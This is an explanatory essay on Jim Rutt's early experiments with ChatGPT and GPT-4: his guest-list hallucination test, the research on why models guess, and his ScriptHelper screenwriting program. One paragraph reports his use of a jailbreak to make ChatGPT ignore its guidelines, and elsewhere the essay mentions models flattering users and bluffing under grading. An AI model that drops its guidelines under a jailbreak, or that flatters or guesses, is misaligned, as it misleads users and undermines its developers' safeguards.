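# Jim Rutt on ChatGPT and GPT-4: his tests, his screenwriting program and his forecasts

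## Who Jim Rutt is and how he first used ChatGPT

Jim Rutt (1953–2026) was an American technology executive and podcast host who started using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, soon after its release in November 2022 and spent much of the following year building software on the same technology. He studied management at MIT, ran technology at the Thomson Corporation (now Thomson Reuters) and in 1999 became chief executive of Network Solutions, which registered internet domain names. He negotiated that company's sale to Verisign and later chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. From 2019 he hosted *The Jim Rutt Show*, a long-form interview podcast. Some of this experience prepared him to judge new products. In *Josh Bernoff on AI, Writing, and Thinking*, an early 2025 episode of the show, he recalled that his first inside job at a technology company was in market research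 and that, as an executive, he decided which new tools his employers should adopt. He also programmed and had dabbled in computational linguistics, the older academic field that tried to make computers handle language. He thought sixty years of work in that field had produced next to nothing compared with the first free version of ChatGPT.

### The models and their vocabulary

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. Rutt explained this adequately for lay listeners in Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg. Software finds correlations between nearby and distant words in the training text and stores them in the network's parameters, adjustable numbers that Rutt compared to synapses. Given some words, the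 trained network computes which words would plausibly follow. Rutt was less reliable on the sizes of models. He said that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first public ChatGPT, was almost ten times the size of GPT-3, a figure that OpenAI had never published.

Prediction of this kind also explains the models' best-known fault. Thousands of texts tell the life of George Washington, so the likeliest continuation of a question about him tends to be true. Far fewer texts mention Jim Rutt, and when he asked for his own biography the model filled the gaps with plausible inventions. The usual name for such a false but plausible statement is a hallucination. (Rutt later made a test of it, using the guest list of his own show.)

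The names GPT-3 and ChatGPT confused many people in early 2023, and Rutt asked his guest Dan Shipper, co-founder of the business and technology newsletter Every, how they differed. Shipper explained in The Jim Rutt Show's *Dan Shipper on Practical Applications of GPT-3* that GPT-3 is a model, while ChatGPT is both a variant that OpenAI trained further to hold conversations and the website where people talk to it. Programmers reach a model through an API, a connection over which their own software sends text and receives the reply. The chat window brought in the general public, but programmers had been able to use GPT-3 through an API long before ChatGPT, as Peter Wang, co-founder of the software company Anaconda, pointed out in The Jim Rutt Show's *Peter Wang on AI, Copyright, and the Future of Intelligence*.

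A prompt is the text that a user or program sends to a model, including any standing instructions. Models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. In February 2023, Shipper said that the limit for OpenAI's latest models was about 4,000 tokens, or some 3,000 words, and that the price was two cents per thousand tokens. The model keeps no memory between requests, so a chat program resends the earlier conversation with every new message, and a long conversation eventually exceeds the window. Rutt had noticed that ChatGPT seemed to remember whole working sessions and did not know whether it had a limit. Shipper said his understanding was that the limit was 8,000 tokens and that ChatGPT got around it by selecting relevant earlier passages, but he cited nothing from OpenAI.

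Shipper had used a similar method to ask questions about years of his own diaries. His script cuts the diaries into short pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings work like coordinates on a map, with passages of similar meaning close together. The script then finds the pieces most likely to answer the question and adds them to the prompt with it. Rutt saw at once that he could do the same with his podcast transcripts and guessed that a first version would take him an afternoon. *Explore every episode of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show*, a catalogue of the programme, dates the Shipper interview (Currents 082) to 22 February 2023 and lists a "Jim Rutt Show Chatbot" among the links for 7 March.

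### The dates and the record

Rutt did not come to ChatGPT cold. The notes to The Jim Rutt Show's *Connor Leahy on Deep Learning* (2021) mention a research project with GPT-3 that he was already proposing eighteen months before the release. The main dates after that are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 February 2023 | Rutt publishes the Shipper interview |
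| 14 March 2023 | Rutt gains access to GPT-4 |
| 23 March to 4 April 2023 | He publishes four interviews on AI: two with Forrest Landry on catastrophic risk, one with Shivanshu Purohit on open-source models, one with Melanie Mitchell on testing and understanding |
| About 20 April 2023 | He records the Clearer Thinking interview, which appears on 1 June |
| Much of 2023 | He writes a program that drafts film scripts |
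| 2 January 2025 | He publishes the Wang interview |
| Between 2 January and 18 March 2025 | He publishes the Bernoff interview |

The April date is an inference from Rutt's remark to Greenberg that the company Stability AI had released two small language models "yesterday". That release came on 19 April. The date matters a little because AI was changing quickly in the spring of 2023, and a listener in June would have thought some of his six-week-old remarks were more current than they were.

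Nearly everything known about his first months with ChatGPT comes from conversations like these, in which one experienced user tells anecdotes from memory, in one important case more than two years later. *The Jim Rutt Show* heads its transcripts with a notice that they are rough, that neither host nor guest has revised them, and that readers should check with the show before quoting. The Bernoff transcript dates the same newspaper article to November 2023 in one place and November 2024 in another. In the Clearer Thinking transcript, which comes from a different producer, Rutt says GPT-4 can easily write an essay of 800,000 words. He had just said that earlier models lost coherence after about 500, so he presumably said something like 800 to 1,000. His general meaning is usually clear, but a single figure or an odd word may be a transcription error. Rutt died in May 2026, so these details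 can no longer be checked with him.

### What he did with it

Rutt told Bernoff that the second thing he asked ChatGPT to do was write a school essay comparing Herman Melville's *Billy Budd* with a similar novel by Joseph Conrad, the type of question his eleventh-grade English teacher used to set. By 2025 he could not say which Conrad novel it was. He thought his rigorous teacher would have given the essay a B, and that a strict, old-style first-year university English course would have failed it. He had deliberately picked books he knew, which is the right way to set such a test, but he had read them some fifty-five years earlier, and he was guessing how other people would have graded the essay.

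Bernoff, an editor and the author of *Writing Without Bullshit*, asked what Rutt had learned about the two books. Rutt said he had learned nothing because he had already read them, but then conceded that the essay had probably reminded him of some things. Bernoff thought that schools have turned essay writing into a formula, and that language models are very good at form but cannot identify what is significant. If he is right, a B from a school and a fail from a university is roughly what we would expect, since a schoolteacher has more reason to reward an orderly comparison for its own sake.

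By February 2023 Rutt was using ChatGPT for real correspondence. He had decided to leave a board of advisers and wanted a letter that gave a good reason and kept everyone's goodwill. He noted down his thoughts and ChatGPT wrote the letter. He said the job took less than a minute, and that a worse letter would have taken him an hour to write himself. The hour is an estimate, and it is unclear whether the minute includes the note-taking or a final read-through. A hallucination had little room to do harm, because Rutt supplied the facts and could check the whole text at a glance. The risk was also low when he asked ChatGPT for names for things, another of his early uses. He told Bernoff that most of the suggestions were bad, but now and then one was right or set him thinking. He and a friend were also trying to get a film script out of ChatGPT. His impression was that he used it almost as much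 as Google.

Rutt also used chatbots for fun. Character.AI, whose founders had worked on conversational models at Google, offers imitations of real and fictional people, and Rutt talked there with J.R.R. Tolkien, Socrates, Aristotle and Tony Soprano, the television gangster. Soprano impressed him most. The chatbot steered the conversation and asked him questions, and when Rutt told it that his father came from northern New Jersey, it pursued the subject. Rutt supposed that all the characters ran on the same fixed model with something added for each one, but he did not know what. Shipper had built his own Socrates with a prompt that told the model to be Socrates, be warm, ask good questions and give no advice. His program sent the prompt again with every turn, along with the conversation so far.

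The example Rutt described to Shipper with the most admiration was by Stephen Reid, a programmer with no background in AI. Reid took the transcripts of all the podcast's episodes, extracted about 125 topics, and drew a map that links episodes by the topics they share. He then sent GPT-3 a template prompt for each topic through the API and got back an essay of three or four paragraphs. Reid told Rutt that he had needed to correct only three of the hundred-odd essays.

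That would be an error rate of two or three per cent, surprisingly low for a model that Rutt accused of lying all the time. The topics may partly explain it. One that Rutt mentioned, complexity science, has a large literature, and he said the models did well where training text was plentiful. The rate also depends on how closely Reid read and what he thought worth correcting, and the figure comes second-hand, through Rutt.

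Rutt was sometimes more enthusiastic than the evidence justified. Shipper had asked GPT-3 to infer his Myers-Briggs personality type from his diaries. GPT-3 replied that the question was difficult, then offered an educated guess, which Shipper considered correct. Rutt read the answer aloud and marvelled at how human its nuance seemed, especially the way it appeared to rate its own confidence. But hedged phrases are common in the text that such models learn from, and a model can reproduce them without estimating how reliable its answer is. One correct answer among sixteen possible types is also weak evidence.

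### Reservations, and a quarrel over restrictions

He was more guarded about the technology in general. He told Shipper that GPT-3 "does lie all the time" but was still good for a lot of things. By lying he meant hallucinating, which involves no intent to deceive. He added that he would not let such a model control a scalpel in brain surgery, at least not that month. He also liked to repeat Wang's remark that the systems of the time, though they seemed impressive, were at the stage of the Wright brothers' 1903 flight at Kitty Hawk. When Rutt brought this up in their interview, recorded in December 2024, Wang thought the comparison was too generous and proposed the airship instead.

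Rutt was far more annoyed by the limits that companies put on their models' answers, which he called "nanny rails", than by the errors. ChatGPT refused requests that it classed as mean or harmful, and Rutt complained that it would write a tirade against one American president but not against another. He thought the companies had built in their own prejudices. He had been playing with a well-known "jailbreak", a prompt that gets ChatGPT to ignore its guidelines. He wanted models to come with no restrictions, so that users could add their own. He would limit a model before giving it to a twelve-year-old to learn chemistry, but he saw no reason to accept limits for himself. He reported no test of political bias and was vague about which president ChatGPT wouldn't write a tirade against.

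Shipper partly disagreed. He too wanted people to be able to run models themselves, because he was sending his private diaries to OpenAI and doubted that the average person should. But he thought some guard rails were sensible on a product released to millions of people at once. The company has to decide what the product may say and how it should treat copyright and artists' rights, and he thought nobody yet had good answers to those questions. Both men thought unrestricted models should exist, but they differed over what a mass-market product should do by default. Rutt's example of the twelve-year-old supports part of Shipper's point, because a company with millions of users cannot easily tell which of them are twelve.

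Rutt replied that the dispute would not matter for long, since he expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to trail the big companies' products by 12 to 18 months. He had an interest in such models himself. He told Shipper that he was helping someone work on one, and told Greenberg two months later that he would probably put money into open projects. Greenberg raised a harder objection than Shipper had. A company that serves its model through an API can watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible, but nobody can do this once the model is on the user's own machine. Rutt said that this did not worry him much. He argued that the methods were public, that a single rich cryptocurrency investor could pay for the training, and that people would just have to deal with it. These are reasons to think open models could not be stopped, but they do not address how much damage people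 could do by misusing them.

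## What he found when he tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Rutt's most informative test was to ask the models for the ten most prominent guests on his own podcast. He told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that about five of the ten people GPT-3.5 named had never appeared, while nine of GPT-4's were real guests, and sometimes all ten. The false names were always people he could plausibly have invited. While they talked, Greenberg asked ChatGPT the same question about his own podcast and got five real guests and five people who had never been on it, a couple of whom he had been planning to invite. He did not mention which model he was using, so his result supports Rutt's general point more than the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

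Rutt chose the question because he was, he said, "on the edge of GPT's knowledge". The models contained a little information about his podcast and career. A question about George Washington could not have shown a difference between them, because both would get the main facts of his life right. A question about someone absent from the training text could not have shown one either. Rutt could also mark the answers from memory in a few seconds.

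With only ten names from each model, however, two equally good models would differ by four or more correct names about one time in ten by chance. Rutt's "sometimes 10 out of 10" implies that he ran the test repeatedly, which makes luck a less likely explanation, and he had the same impression when he tried other obscure facts. But he never said how many times he ran it. He also counted any past guest as correct, prominent or not.

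A single run also cannot show how consistently a model answers. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. Even in late 2026, the leading model scored 92.4 per cent, so there was about one easy question in thirteen that it did not get right every time.

### Why a model invents guests

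Rutt thought the inventions came from weak signals, with the model producing something plausible but wrong where the training text offers only a few faint correlations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea that supports him on the main point.

They start with a task that is easier than writing. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of plausible false ones and wants a program to sort them. Any language model can do this, because it assigns each statement a probability, and one can count everything above a certain probability as true. A model that sorts badly must be giving a good deal of probability to false statements, so it will also produce some of them when it writes. Kalai and colleagues prove that

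error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid answers, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so V/E is tiny. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, tends to keep δ small as well. That leaves about twice the sorting error.

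Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can tell a correct one from a wrong one only if it appeared in the training text. Einstein's birthday is in countless documents, but an obscure person's may be in a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts like these, the error rate of a model fresh from pretraining should be at least about the fraction that occur exactly once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items turn up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all.

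A podcast's guest list is more like the obituary example than the Einstein one, though the comparison is loose. There are many right answers, and guests follow a pattern because a host tends to invite a certain sort of person. A model that has learned the pattern but not the list will name likely guests, which would explain why the guests it invented included people Greenberg would later invite.

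Rutt blamed these errors on a "statistical network of words", but Kalai and colleagues argue that any system that closely fits the patterns of human language will make them, whether or not it works word by word. Besides the errors caused by weak signals, a model can also learn falsehoods from a strong signal, because training text repeats some of them often.

Rutt's account also leaves out why the model guesses instead of stopping when it runs out of names. Kalai and colleagues attribute this largely to grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. A model that guesses a birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Of ten widely used tests that they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests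 and so, on this argument, train them to guess. Rutt's question also encouraged guessing, because he wanted ten names and a model that gave only five reliable ones would have seemed to ignore his request.

They propose stating the penalty for mistakes in the question. A model might be told to answer only if it is more than 90 per cent confident, with one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and minus nine for a mistake. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. A ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave almost three times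 as many wrong answers. The comparison is good evidence that a model can avoid many errors while giving only slightly fewer right answers. It is weaker evidence that grading caused the bluffing, because the two models differ in other ways and Kalai and colleagues did not test the idea by training a model under the new scoring.

### Factual tests since then

Rutt's test with ten names didn't separate how much factual knowledge a model has from how it behaves when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* measures the two separately, with 6,000 questions on subjects from law to software engineering. Its index runs from −100 to 100; right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer carries no penalty. In the paper that introduced the test, the best model scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has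 reached 44. That is great progress, but even the model with the most right answers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered only 67 per cent of the questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The lowest rate, 1 per cent, belongs to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, which must have declined to answer almost every question it could not answer correctly. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this unreleased Google model has the best rate among models that get at least 45 per cent of the questions right, and describes it as hallucinating on 4.2 per cent of factual questions. If the figure follows Artificial Analysis's definition, it covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and false answers make up at most 2.3 per cent of the whole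 test.

Newer models do not always bluff less. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 has to answer from memory, it declines less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Web search helps, because a chatbot that can look up a podcast's episode list no longer needs to remember the guests. But Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

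### Essays, programs and searches

Rutt's judgements on longer work were rougher than those from the guest-list test. He said that GPT-4 kept to its subject much better than GPT-3.5 in essays, though the figure of 800,000 words is garbled. He estimated that GPT-4 could take in at most about 3,500 words through the API.

On code, he considered GPT-3.5 "perfectly great" for a Python program of 20 to 50 lines and hopeless for a major application. He guessed that GPT-4 could manage 300 lines, but said he had not pushed it hard enough to know. Testers now use far bigger jobs. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports scores of 95 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must repair real software well enough to pass automatic checks, and 90 per cent on Vibe Code Bench, in which it builds whole web applications. Neither test counts lines or includes the GPT-4 of March 2023, so they cannot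 show whether his guess was right at the time, but it is long out of date as a guide to what models can do. Rutt noticed the change himself. In The Jim Rutt Show's *David Shapiro on Mastering AI Tools for Research*, a 2025 interview with a writer and video maker on AI, he described a friend with no technical background who was building big applications alone. The friend's advice was to assume that the model can do a job and then see whether it fails.

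He had also tried the two main rivals to ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. He ranked Google's Bard far below GPT-4 and arguably below GPT-3.5, but didn't mention any test to support the ranking. Microsoft had added GPT-4 to its search engine Bing, though Rutt was not entirely convinced that it was GPT-4. He believed the system ran an ordinary search first and then had the model turn the results into readable prose with links. He used it more than he had ever used the old Bing, but still went to Google for "deep and subtle searches".

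Rutt thought a model was better than a search engine for questions such as Hegel's position on a topic, which it could summarise at once, while following links might take fifteen minutes. He thought it was no use for finding the nearest taco stand or for little-known people. Much has been written about Hegel, so this fits what Rutt had learned from the guest list. Greenberg instead used GPT-4 when he could check the answer quickly, or when it did not matter if one answer in ten was wrong. Greenberg's rule is safer, because a reader who needs a summary of Hegel usually can't spot a mistake in it.

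### Are they simple feed-forward networks?

Rutt told Greenberg that people read too much into language models because, until then, only humans had used language. He was sure the models were neither sentient nor conscious. He called them "simple feed forward neural nets" that had no logic, did not change themselves, and had almost no internal loops.

Most of this is right as a description of the architecture. GPT models are transformers, which choose the next token by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers in one direction. Ordinary use doesn't change their parameters. "Simple" is less fair, because it ignores attention, the operation that recalculates for each input how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

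But this describes only a single pass through the network, and an answer takes many. After each pass, the software adds the new token to the input and runs the network again. This process forms a loop through the text, although Rutt could not find one inside the network. The model can therefore write down an intermediate result and use it later, as a person does in long division on paper.

Kalai and colleagues, for example, asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to reply with only the number. In ten trials it answered two or three, partly because the model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, spells out the word and gets the right answer, one. Weak signals in the training text do not explain this error, and more facts would not have fixed it.

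Developers now train models to write out their working in this way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train its models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Written working may also reduce hallucination. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the company's early reasoning models declined to answer more often than its ordinary ones, perhaps because the extra working let them detect when they lacked the answer.

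Rutt expected the missing logic to come from other programs built around the language model. Some of it has, but training has also added a great deal of logic to the model's own written reasoning. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A model with that score seems to have logic in any useful sense of the word.

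Rutt may well have been right that GPT-4 is not sentient, but its feed-forward design alone does not prove it. His conclusion needed a further premise, for instance that consciousness requires feedback inside the system. Only some theories of consciousness include that requirement, and he did not argue for any of them.

### How he did research in 2025

By the time he spoke to Shapiro, Rutt was doing research-heavy intellectual work for the first time in years, and language models had become central to it. He would give Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a PDF of a classic book and ask for a multilevel outline with a detailed summary under each point. The model took about five minutes, and he spent perhaps forty-five reading the result. He preferred Gemini because other models seemed to handle the beginning or end of a book better than the middle. He accepted that the summary lost some nuance and might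 contain small errors.

He did not describe comparing any of these outlines with the book itself. In 2023 he had tested models on things he already knew, as in the guest-list test, but now he was using them to explore fields he knew only slightly, where he was less likely to notice an error.

His main safeguard was to make models check each other. He took ideas or text from ChatGPT to Anthropic's model, or the other way round, and asked whether a proposed change would improve the document. This should catch an error that only one model makes, but models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. He revised his own drafts with what he called a "critic-in-the-loop approach". He asked a model to reorganise a rough draft to strengthen its argument, then went through it section by section, asking whether each part was consistent with the rest and how to improve it. Some suggestions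 were too detailed or wrong, so he had the model apply only the ones he chose. When he wanted criticism, he told the model to act as a professional editor considering the piece for a particular magazine, because models tended to flatter him in casual chat.

By contrast, Rutt called a paper written on a single request "useless, worse than useless", and he said much the same about film scripts. Shapiro had had a similar problem with a book on the economics of automation. Models gave him generic outlines with no clear thesis, and he had to find a thesis himself, with help from talking to other people.

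Yet Rutt also told Shapiro about a time when a single request had worked. He had promised a small company a tutorial on direct-response marketing and expected to spend eight hours on it. Instead he spent half an hour writing a detailed prompt for ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that searches the web and writes a report. Twenty minutes later he had a text that needed only three changes. The client thought it had taken him days. This is compatible with the other story because the tutorial explained established methods to beginners, whereas a research paper has to contain something new. Rutt also knew the subject well enough to write a precise request and judge the result.

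On The Jim Rutt Show earlier that year, Bernoff, who had spent twenty years at the research firm Forrester, had complained that AI has form without judgement. He used research reports as his example. He said they all look alike, with the same sections, charts and conclusions, so a model can easily produce something that looks exactly like one. He argued that an analyst's real work is to decide which sources and statistics to trust, and to notice when remarks from a vendor and a customer together point to something new.

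Rutt agreed that he would not yet trust a model to decide what mattered. But he said gathering material had taken perhaps 60 per cent of his time as a young market researcher, so Deep Research could save an analyst half the work or more. Bernoff called this an excellent use of the tool. The estimate is probably too high for a modern analyst. Rutt was remembering a job with no librarian and nothing online, and search engines had already removed much of that work. He also did not subtract the time an analyst would need to check what the model had collected.

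Models have improved a good deal since that conversation, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its work, none met the standard it sets for its own employees. The six included the two most capable public models of November 2026. A model can miss that standard for reasons other than poor judgement, so the result does not prove Bernoff right, but it supports Rutt's habit of keeping a person in charge of the final draft.

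## The program he wrote to draft film scripts

ScriptHelper was Rutt's most ambitious experiment with language models, a program meant to turn an idea of a sentence or two into the first draft of a feature film. It began as prompts typed by hand. In February 2023 he told Shipper on The Jim Rutt Show that he and a friend were seeing how close ChatGPT could get to a full-length script. They asked for four characters of roughly the kind they wanted, with names and physical descriptions, then a backstory for each, then 15 plot points to fill the first half-hour. The answers were "not perfect", so a person had to step in, and they were still waiting for ChatGPT to become stable enough to use full-time.

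By April he had a program that sent the prompts through the API, and a professional screenwriter was helping him with the screenwriting. He told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that the program was a prototype and unlikely to become a product. Later that year, in *Brian Chau on AI Pluralism*, a Jim Rutt Show interview with a writer on AI and politics, he said he had started it as a hobby to find out whether language models are creative in the way people are. By then a group was working on it.

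Rutt also described the program in a long essay on Medium. In *Robert Tercek on Intellectual Property in the Time of AI*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show recorded during the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, he said he had added several features since publishing the essay. Tercek, an author and digital media executive in Los Angeles, had been pointing people to the essay because it showed where Rutt got stuck and how he solved those problems.

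Dramatron, a research system from 2022, had already used the basic design. It started from a logline, a one-sentence summary of a story, and used a chain of prompts to produce characters, plot and dialogue. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pioneer of this method for film and theatre scripts.

### From a hint to sixteen scenes

Rutt ran his program live for Greenberg, using GPT-3.5. He started with a stock test example, which he called a hint: a 19-year-old man and a 39-year-old married woman fall in love and have a passionate affair, which ends when her husband kills them both. The program sent this to the model and asked it to invent a film. The model returned a synopsis with details that were not in the hint. The young man is bored with his life, meets the woman in a coffee shop and finds that they have much in common. They meet in secret, and she struggles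 with guilt and the fear of being caught.

The program then sent the synopsis back to the model and asked for 16 scenes. Each came with a title and a description about as long as the original hint. Rutt read out the titles. The transcript has only 15, but one of them, "tragic and bodies found", looks like two run together.

The titles follow the affair in a sensible order from "the mundane life" to "confrontation". But the last four, which come after the bodies are found, are "sense of sadness", "poignant conclusion", "forbidden love" and "regret and remorse". These are moods and themes rather than events, and both lovers are already dead. The model had 16 places to fill and seems to have run out of plot, much as GPT-3.5 ran out of real guests when Rutt asked it for ten.

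The rest of the process was still a plan. This is how things stood in April 2023:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsis | The writer's hint | An outline of the whole film | Running |
| Scene list | The synopsis | Titles and short descriptions | Running |
| Longer scene | A short description, edited by the writer | A detailed account of the scene | Planned |
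| Script | The detailed account, edited by the writer | Dialogue and action | Planned |
| Characters | Personality scores | A character who fits them | Tested separately |
| Emotions | Each character's state in a scene | Dialogue that reflects it | Planned |

Each step's output has to go into the next prompt, since the model retains nothing between requests. The length of a script was another reason to work in pieces. By the film industry's rule of thumb, a page of script makes a minute of film, so a two-hour film needs about 120 pages, far more than the context window could hold. A program that works scene by scene can send a short description and get a few pages back.

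Having a person check each stage stops mistakes from spreading to later ones. If the synopsis gives the husband no reason to become suspicious, for example, every later scene will have the same gap. A writer who notices it in the synopsis can fix it with one sentence instead of rewriting the dialogue of half a dozen scenes. Rutt also wanted the writer to be able to go back to earlier stages. A writer who disliked a scene's dialogue could change the detailed account and regenerate the dialogue, or return to the short description and start the scene again.

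### Characters with scores

Rutt said the characters would be the most interesting part and were his reason for building the program. He planned to describe each one with the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. He had written a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, explaining a 1-to-10 scale for each trait. He could then ask for a character with openness 4, conscientiousness 6, extraversion 1, agreeableness 9 and neuroticism 4, which would describe a very kind person who avoids company. He said the model did create characters to match, which he found "pretty crazy".

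He did not say how he had judged the match. A simple check would be to ask readers who hadn't seen the scores to guess them from the finished dialogue. Without something like this, it is hard to tell whether a character with an extraversion score of 1 talks differently from one with a 4, or whether the model has merely described the first as shy.

Rutt expected to use the OCC model for the characters' feelings, which change from scene to scene while their personalities stay much the same. The model is named after Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, who published it in 1988. It classifies emotions by what a person is reacting to, such as an event that helps or harms their goals, an action they approve or disapprove of, or a thing they like or dislike. Fear, for example, is displeasure at the prospect of an unwanted event. The wife in Rutt's example wants to keep her affair secret,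 so an awkward question from her husband should raise her fear, and rules like this are fairly easy to program.

Rutt wanted the writer to be able to adjust these states by hand. He predicted that raising one character's anxiety would fundamentally change a scene's dialogue, but he added "if I'm correct about this" because he had not built that part. When he described the program to Bernoff two years later, he mentioned properly formatted dialogue but not emotions.

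Style was easier to control. Rutt told Greenberg that adding one line to a prompt could make the model write a synopsis in the style of Hunter S. Thompson, H.L. Mencken or Ernest Hemingway. For a less famous writer, he could include two or three samples and get a "sort of okay" imitation. By the time he spoke to Chau, he had tried long system prompts on models with bigger context windows, and he said they could come fairly close to any style he wanted.

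### Two hours or twenty

Rutt described the results in the early 2025 interview with Bernoff on The Jim Rutt Show. ScriptHelper had an automatic mode in which the user typed two sentences, pressed a button and got a complete script two hours later. Rutt's example was a version of his earlier one, but the lovers were now 25 and 40, and the husband was a lawyer who used his professional tricks to get away with the murders. The script was beautifully formatted, but Rutt said it "sucks".

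The other way of using the program had about 40 steps, with a person involved in every one. Rutt said this could produce the first draft of a 90-minute film in less than 20 hours.

Twenty hours is two and a half working days, so he seems to have got roughly the speed he expected. In February 2023, before he had a program, he guessed that he and his friend could write a first draft in a three-day weekend instead of the usual three or four months. In April he was aiming to draft a two-hour film in one to three days, compared with three months to a year for a person. He told Chau two days, maybe three.

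These figures are all Rutt's own. He had no control group and reported no outside readers. He said what people "could" do in under 20 hours, but not how many scripts anyone had finished this way. He also called the automatic script bad but never said how good the guided one was, so a listener can't tell how much the extra 18 hours improved the result.

The comparison with human writers is loose too. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which would make ScriptHelper about 25 times faster. But a screenwriter who takes three months over a draft may spend much of that time thinking, researching or doing other jobs, whereas Rutt was presumably counting hours at the keyboard. He was more careful with Tercek, saying that the program would certainly make someone a faster writer and might make them a better one. He used the threefold gain he thought programmers were getting from GPT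 as a guide.

Screenwriters had told Rutt that the first draft was the hardest part, and that they were good at the selecting, rewriting and polishing that come afterwards. But he also told Greenberg that any serious writer will say writing is mostly rewriting. If so, ScriptHelper sped up the hardest part but left most of the work still to be done, and a weak draft could make that work take longer.

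### Why the automatic script was bad

Bernoff thought the script was formulaic because Rutt had told the program to follow a formula. Rutt replied that he hadn't. He said he had simply relied on the information about films already in the model, and that the results varied from one run to the next.

Both can be right. A model trained on many stories will tend towards the most common plot turns unless something steers it away, so it can be formulaic without being told to be. The bored young man and the coffee shop in the live demonstration are good examples. The hint was also partly responsible, since it already contained a familiar plot and its ending.

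John August, the screenwriter of *Big Fish* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, had found the same fault within weeks of ChatGPT's release. He tried it on his podcast *Scriptnotes* with his co-host Craig Mazin and the director Rian Johnson. They asked it for the plot of a new film, set in space, in Johnson's *Knives Out* detective series. In *How ChatGPT resets the levels*, August (2022) reports that the three found the sentences surprisingly good but the plot generic, as if ChatGPT had copied ideas from the first film. Like *Knives Out*, the version he printed has a rich man's apparent suicide, a family full of suspects and a loyal assistant called Marta.

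August then asked for the scene in which the detective first meets Marta. The detective shows his badge and asks about her employer's last days. She replies that her employer was a good man under some stress, and the detective thanks her and leaves. August called the scene "functional but weightless". He could follow it but found no nuance or motivation, despite the many stage directions for the characters to nod, hesitate and smile.

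A more specific defect is that nothing changes for anyone in August's scene. Mirowski and colleagues quote the screenwriting teacher Robert McKee, who defines a scene as action that changes something of value in a character's life. Here the detective learns nothing he can use, and Marta has nothing to gain or lose by answering. A prompt asking for Hemingway's short sentences would not have fixed this, because it would not have given Marta a secret.

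August's test was harsh because he typed a single line and accepted the result. He did not give ChatGPT a detailed outline or tell it what either character wanted. He was already familiar with such tools, having invested in Sudowrite, an AI writing program. In June 2022 the data scientist Stephen Follows had also told him about trying to write a screenplay with a friend using AI.

### What later tests add

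Fabula, a writing program that Mirowski and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, addresses the faults August described. Like ScriptHelper, it works downwards from a plan of the whole story to scenes and then to script, and the writer can edit or regenerate the text at every level. It also divides scenes into beats, passages of up to about ten lines in which something dramatically significant happens. The program has the model generate a description of what each important character wants, what they stand to lose and what is in their way before it writes a scene. To avoid clichés, it first has the model list well-known stories that the new one should not resemble. Rutt said his automatic mode left such things to the model's general knowledge of films.

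Mirowski and colleagues developed Fabula through interviews and writing sessions with 42 experts. Some of the experts objected to the plan because they doubted that one kind of story structure suits every tradition. Much Chinese, Japanese and Korean storytelling, for example, uses a four-part form instead of the three acts common in Western screenwriting manuals. A program with a built-in structure may therefore replace one formula with another.

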